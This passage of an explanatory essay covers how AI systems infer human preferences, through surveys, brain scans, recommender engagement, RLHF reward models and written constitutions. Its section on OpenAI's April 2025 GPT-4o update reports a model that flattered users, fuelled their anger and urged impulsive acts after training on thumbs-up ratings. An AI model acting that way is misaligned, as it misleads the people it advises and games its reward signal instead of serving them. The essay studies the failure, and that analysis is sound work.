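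High agreement of this kind can hide poor knowledge of the individual, since many people give the same answer to a survey question. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, built simulated versions of people from their answers to some 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations averaged only about 0.2. Newer models may do better. Still, a shopping assistant that relied mostly on what similar shoppers tend to want could seem accurate while missing a shopper's unusual preferences.

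In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked a representative sample of 500 Americans for the values behind their choices. Participants considered how a chatbot should answer someone in a difficult situation, such as a girl who is thinking about an abortion. Each participant told a language model what they would pay attention to when giving the advice, and the model summarised the answer as a value, such as helping the girl find people she can trust. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph.

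Like Armstrong's proposal, this process collects specific concerns along with judgements about which should prevail. Eighty-nine percent of participants felt that it had represented them well, and as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. But they might also have approved of a fluent, inaccurate summary of their values, since people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted statements of that kind as their own when they weren't. A stricter test would give some participants a summary with one value altered and count how many objected.

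### Measuring value in the brain

Armstrong's definition concerns what goes on inside a person's head, so brain scans might offer a way around people's unreliable answers. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 imaging studies and found that activity in two regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, rises with how much a person values what is in front of her. This holds for both money and other rewards.

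Predicting individual choices is harder. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson and colleagues (2007) scanned 26 people while they looked at products and prices and decided what to buy. Activity in three brain regions predicted about 60% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers have since predicted later choices from scans of people who were only looking at the goods, which shows that at least some trace of a preference exists before anyone asks for a decision.

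These scans measure an overall value, much like the single score that researchers found inside language models, but a partial preference also has content. A scan might show that Alice valued calling at the poker table, but it wouldn't show whether she wanted the money or Bob. It might show that the biscuits appealed to the shopper without distinguishing their taste from the comfort of a habit.

Brain scans don't necessarily avoid the influence of context either. Plassmann and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, gave 20 people the same wine twice, once with a price of $10 and once with a price of $90. People said they enjoyed it more at the higher price, and activity also rose in a brain region associated with pleasantness. The price seems to have changed the experience as well as the report of it. A machine that measured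 the wine's value directly from the brain would still have to choose between the measurement at $10 and the one at $90.

### Imperfect measurement or preferences made by asking

One interpretation of these findings is that people already have preferences, which every question measures with some error. The other is that people partly construct their preferences when they answer, from whatever the situation brings to mind. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*.

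If the first is right, Armstrong's weights are reasonably sound. He already gives each one an average and a standard deviation, taken over many phrasings of the question. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the average of sixteen independent answers has a quarter of the error of a single answer. The investigator only has to correct for known distortions, such as the effect of a large prize on the prices people state.

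If the second is right, the average depends on which questions the investigator included, and a larger sample won't fix that. In the shopper's circle of fruit, yoghurt and biscuits, Armstrong's rule put fruit 1½ units above biscuits, because her preference for biscuits over fruit had weight 1 and the other two preferences had weight 2. Suppose her preference for biscuits over fruit has weight 1 when the question follows a remark about health, and weight 3 when it follows a remark about birthdays. With a weight of 3, the same rule puts biscuits 1¼ units above fruit. The average weight of 2 makes fruit and biscuits equal, but only because the investigator asked both versions equally often.

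A machine could instead record the weight as a range from 1 to 3 and use a set of utility functions. Some would rank fruit above biscuits and others the reverse, so the machine would leave that choice to her. It should also avoid asking the same person a long series of similar questions, because her later answers may be consistent only because she remembers the first.

The evidence supports different interpretations for different judgments. People are fairly consistent about which of two similar, familiar things is better, and transparently random numbers hardly affect their answers. Error describes the remaining inconsistency in those comparisons well enough. Judgments of how much better one thing is than another seem more like something people work out when asked, particularly when the things are of different kinds. Unfortunately, Armstrong's rule needs these strengths of preference most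 where preferences conflict.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking each person the same questions about their partial preferences twice, some weeks apart and in a different order, and running the synthesis on each set of answers. If the weights varied but the two utility functions ranked most outcomes alike, the instability would matter much less than it does for the shopper's biscuits.

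## Observation of deployed systems: recommenders and language models

Video apps and social networks treat what people watch and click as evidence of what they want, and chatbot developers train their models on people's choices between answers. Because these products have so many users, they can expose failures that small experiments miss. But nobody has a record of what users truly want, so researchers can only compare one imperfect kind of evidence with another, such as clicks with survey answers.

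### Clicks as wants

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes, and so relied on what economists call revealed preferences.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure comes from how it infers their preferences, not from greed.

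The paper models each user as two decision-makers. The considered self decides whether to open the app. While the user is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and consuming it means giving up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self only reacts to items. With probability p, which the paper calls *moreishness*, an item appeals to the impulsive self and she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self can leave.

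Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. She then stays for another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and still cost W each. On average, therefore,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The shopper doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative. Suppose she watches cookery videos, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Videos | q | p | Session length | Benefit to her |
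|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish moreish videos from ones that interest a user for longer. If it keeps making its videos more moreish, her sessions will lengthen until she suddenly gives up the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that, when only moreishness varies, the user gets no benefit from the longest sessions. Moreishness can also accompany quality. If quality v rose by 0.8 for each unit of moreishness p, her benefit would climb from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, and then start to fall.

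The considered self decides whether to open the app, so that decision is better evidence than how long she stays. Some researchers have designed recommenders around when people return. But in this model she would return for a benefit of 1 as well as for 9, so returning shows only that the benefit is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, a normative assumption that settles the case of the biscuits by definition.

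### What Twitter's algorithm chose and what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

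The table gives the difference between the tweets the algorithm selected and the latest tweets, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So the two kinds of preference conflicted for political tweets, though overall they roughly agreed, since people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people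 want in some areas and a bad one in others, and a platform can't tell which from engagement alone.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences by taking the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose, mostly because the new timeline dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore show people less from those they disagree with. Nobody used the new timeline, so its effect on engagement is unknown.

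When a person had rated several tweets equally, the researchers favoured those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the timeline's bias towards the person's own side. Users hadn't asked for this rule, so it reflects the designers' view of what is good for users.

The audit covers a single moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Their answers also may not reflect what they wanted. Someone who says in a survey that they don't want angry political tweets may be expressing a considered preference or giving the answer they think is respectable.

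Platforms can now use language models to describe a person's tastes in words. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform about labels a model had given to groups of videos from their viewing history. Over 80% thought the label described the videos very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject, so an accurate description of what people watched does not always describe what they want.

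### How a comparison becomes a reward

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by scoring answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

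P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options. Suppose someone asks whether date syrup is healthier than sugar. Answer A explains that the syrup is mostly sugar, and answer B praises it as a natural choice. Both scores start at 0, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. A rater picks A. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 minus the predicted chance of that choice, which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted chance of A rises to 73%. If a second rater also picks A, each score changes by only 0.27, to 0.77 and −0.77, and the prediction rises to 82%. In a real network, the same adjustment would also change the scores of similar answers.

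With many raters, the gap between the scores approaches the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, as with the thrillers and comedies. If 73% pick A, the gap is about 1.

The formula makes strong assumptions about the rater. Each answer has one fixed score for her, and only the difference between two scores affects her choice, so it doesn't matter which answer she reads first or what she rated a minute earlier. She makes more mistakes when the answers are close in quality, but her mistakes don't favor any particular kind of answer. If a real rater reliably picks the more flattering answer, the reward model will treat flattery as quality.

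In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on the method, Lambert points out that people's preferences drift as they label successive examples, and that how the choices appear on screen can influence those preferences. He adds that a reward model at best compresses many considerations into a single number.

Developers usually pool their raters too. If 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, the short answers score about 0.4 higher. One person with a mild preference for brevity would produce the same gap. A chatbot that maximises the score will write short answers for everyone.

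The gap also reflects how reliably raters agree, which can differ from how much they care. If 99% prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. If only 73% notice that an answer about medicines leaves out a dangerous interaction, the gap is 1. Armstrong's weights are supposed to measure how much something matters to a person, so these comparisons alone can't determine them.

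Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% never defined values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. The first figure is unsurprising, because Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations of four well-known works on this kind of training. One of those works, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, did, however, acknowledge that its method fitted the model to a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers.

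### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

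OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this signal and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the candid answer has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.05, but if they count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.2.

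The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to release the model. The company later called this "the wrong call". The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it probably had the same fault as the training signal.

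The answers could fail to give users what they wanted even though users had rated them highly, because someone can enjoy a compliment and still not want an adviser who flatters her. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one answer, and nobody had asked users what sort of adviser they wanted. OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

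OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but a machine could still satisfy people in the long run by changing what they want, as Carroll and colleagues illustrated with Bob.

### Adding written principles

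Developers now combine ratings with written descriptions of how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then rewards it for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In the method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the constitution's principles. The model then judges pairs of answers by the same principles, and these judgements replace human ratings of which answer is less harmful. The constitution was a short list at first, but by 2026 it had become a long public document, and Anthropic still based its models' training on it.

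A principle can counteract a known fault in the ratings, such as their bias towards flattery, if training gives it enough weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users even though the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. Principles are also normative assumptions that a company makes on its users' behalf, so they don't reveal what a particular person wants. Because they are written in ordinary language, they work only if the model's use of words like "honest" and "harmful" roughly matches what people mean by them.

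### Whether language models have already solved the problem

Language models do understand such words fairly well, and some people think this solves much of the problem of inferring human values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, directed this argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's researchers had long warned that it would be hard to specify what people value. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for her mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws the mother out of it. GPT-4 would not misunderstand the wish this way.

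Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He thought engineers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as an adequate "human value function". He stressed that people can read and use this answer, which they couldn't do if the knowledge merely existed inside the model. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the problem was completely solved.

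By 2026 others were making a broader case that people can now convey their intentions to a computer. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had explained that a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms the machine could process, which looked hopeless. A language model learns the word from how people use it, so developers can refer to happiness in plain English. Models also infer unstated intentions. If a child asks where to find the farm her dog went to live on, a model can work out that the dog probably died and suggest that she ask her parents. People who make this case generally accept that choosing the right values and getting a model to apply them consistently are still unsolved problems.

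This is progress on one part of Armstrong's agenda, since general learning methods have produced much of the theory of mind that he expected engineers to build in. The impossibility theorem still holds, because the models learned from text in which people constantly explain each other's motives. They picked up the shared normative assumptions in that text, including any errors in them.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a very capable machine to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the difficulty was getting something as complicated as human values into the machine's own preferences, rather than only into its predictions. Another commenter observed that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, yet nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair, since a model inside the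 system could follow the system's reasoning in a way that a stranger on the phone could not. Some also asked how anyone could know that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

Yudkowsky's reply concerns how a machine uses what it knows, so it doesn't contradict most of Barnett's claim about inference. But inference and use can't be separated completely, because a judge that is accurate about ordinary outcomes may fail once a powerful system searches for whatever the judge scores most highly. OpenAI found thumbs ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong, yet training a model to get good ratings was probably one reason it flattered people. Vojta Kovařík, a commenter, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would survive much stronger optimisation.

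### Text and the individual

One of Barnett's critics described what a language model learns as a model of "human discourse about morality". People write about resolutions to give up sugar more than they write about each packet of biscuits they eat, and some people write far more than others. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults, using a theory that divides moral concerns into types such as fairness and loyalty. Most models gave more weight than the average American to the concerns that liberals emphasise, and more capable models were further from the average. The author calls these results preliminary. The difference could come from developers' later training as well as from the text the models learned from, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the models are wrong.

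A helper needs to know what one particular person values, and a simulation can miss this even when it matches most of her survey answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with further results from its 19 studies of simulated people. Its accuracy score depends on how close a prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when she answered 5 earns 0.83. The correlations measure how well the predictions tracked differences between people.

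| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers barely improved the accuracy, because a model can do well by knowing how people usually respond. This also explains why two later analyses of the same people can seem to disagree. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that people matched their own earlier answers at a rate of 0.82 and a model matched them at 0.76. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds a much larger gap after subtracting the average answer to each question, which leaves only how each person differs from others. About 55% of that remaining variation came from particular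 people's stable responses to particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this part, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered 10%.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the model, which hadn't seen the earlier answers to those questions. Stronger models may also do better. Most of the questions concerned personality, money and reasoning, so they don't directly test moral views. Answers to new questions are even harder to predict. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier method that filled in people's missing answers well but did less well on questions nobody had been asked.

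Even the moral judgements of people in general may be difficult to predict. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), language models working without extra structure matched human judgements of six kinds of action about 44 to 46% of the time. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would have matched about 33% of the time. Some of the models were small, such as Llama 8B, and larger models gave steadier answers.

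### When the description misleads

Barnett's proposal depends on someone describing each outcome to the model, and unfamiliar outcomes are the hardest to describe well. Armstrong's plucked chicken illustrates the danger, but with only one trick question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides a larger test, in which four models from 2024 and 2025 judged 2,939 accounts of everyday disputes and nearly 30,000 altered versions. The accounts came from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model's verdict was more likely to flip when its answers to the original account had already varied.

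People's answers also change with the wording and order of questions, so some of these flips may reflect human values that are underdefined. In that case a model shouldn't have a firm verdict. Its inconsistency could even be useful, because the model could judge the same case several times and ask the person whenever its answers disagreed. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* gives this idea some support, since the model there tended to be least accurate on the questions that people answered inconsistently.

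As a warning sign, though, inconsistency would miss many fragile verdicts that looked firm at first. Its correlation with how often a verdict flipped ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. It would not help when every version of a description omits the same important fact. On Armstrong's puzzle, for example, a model could give the same confident answer a hundred times without accounting for the possibility of a chicken.
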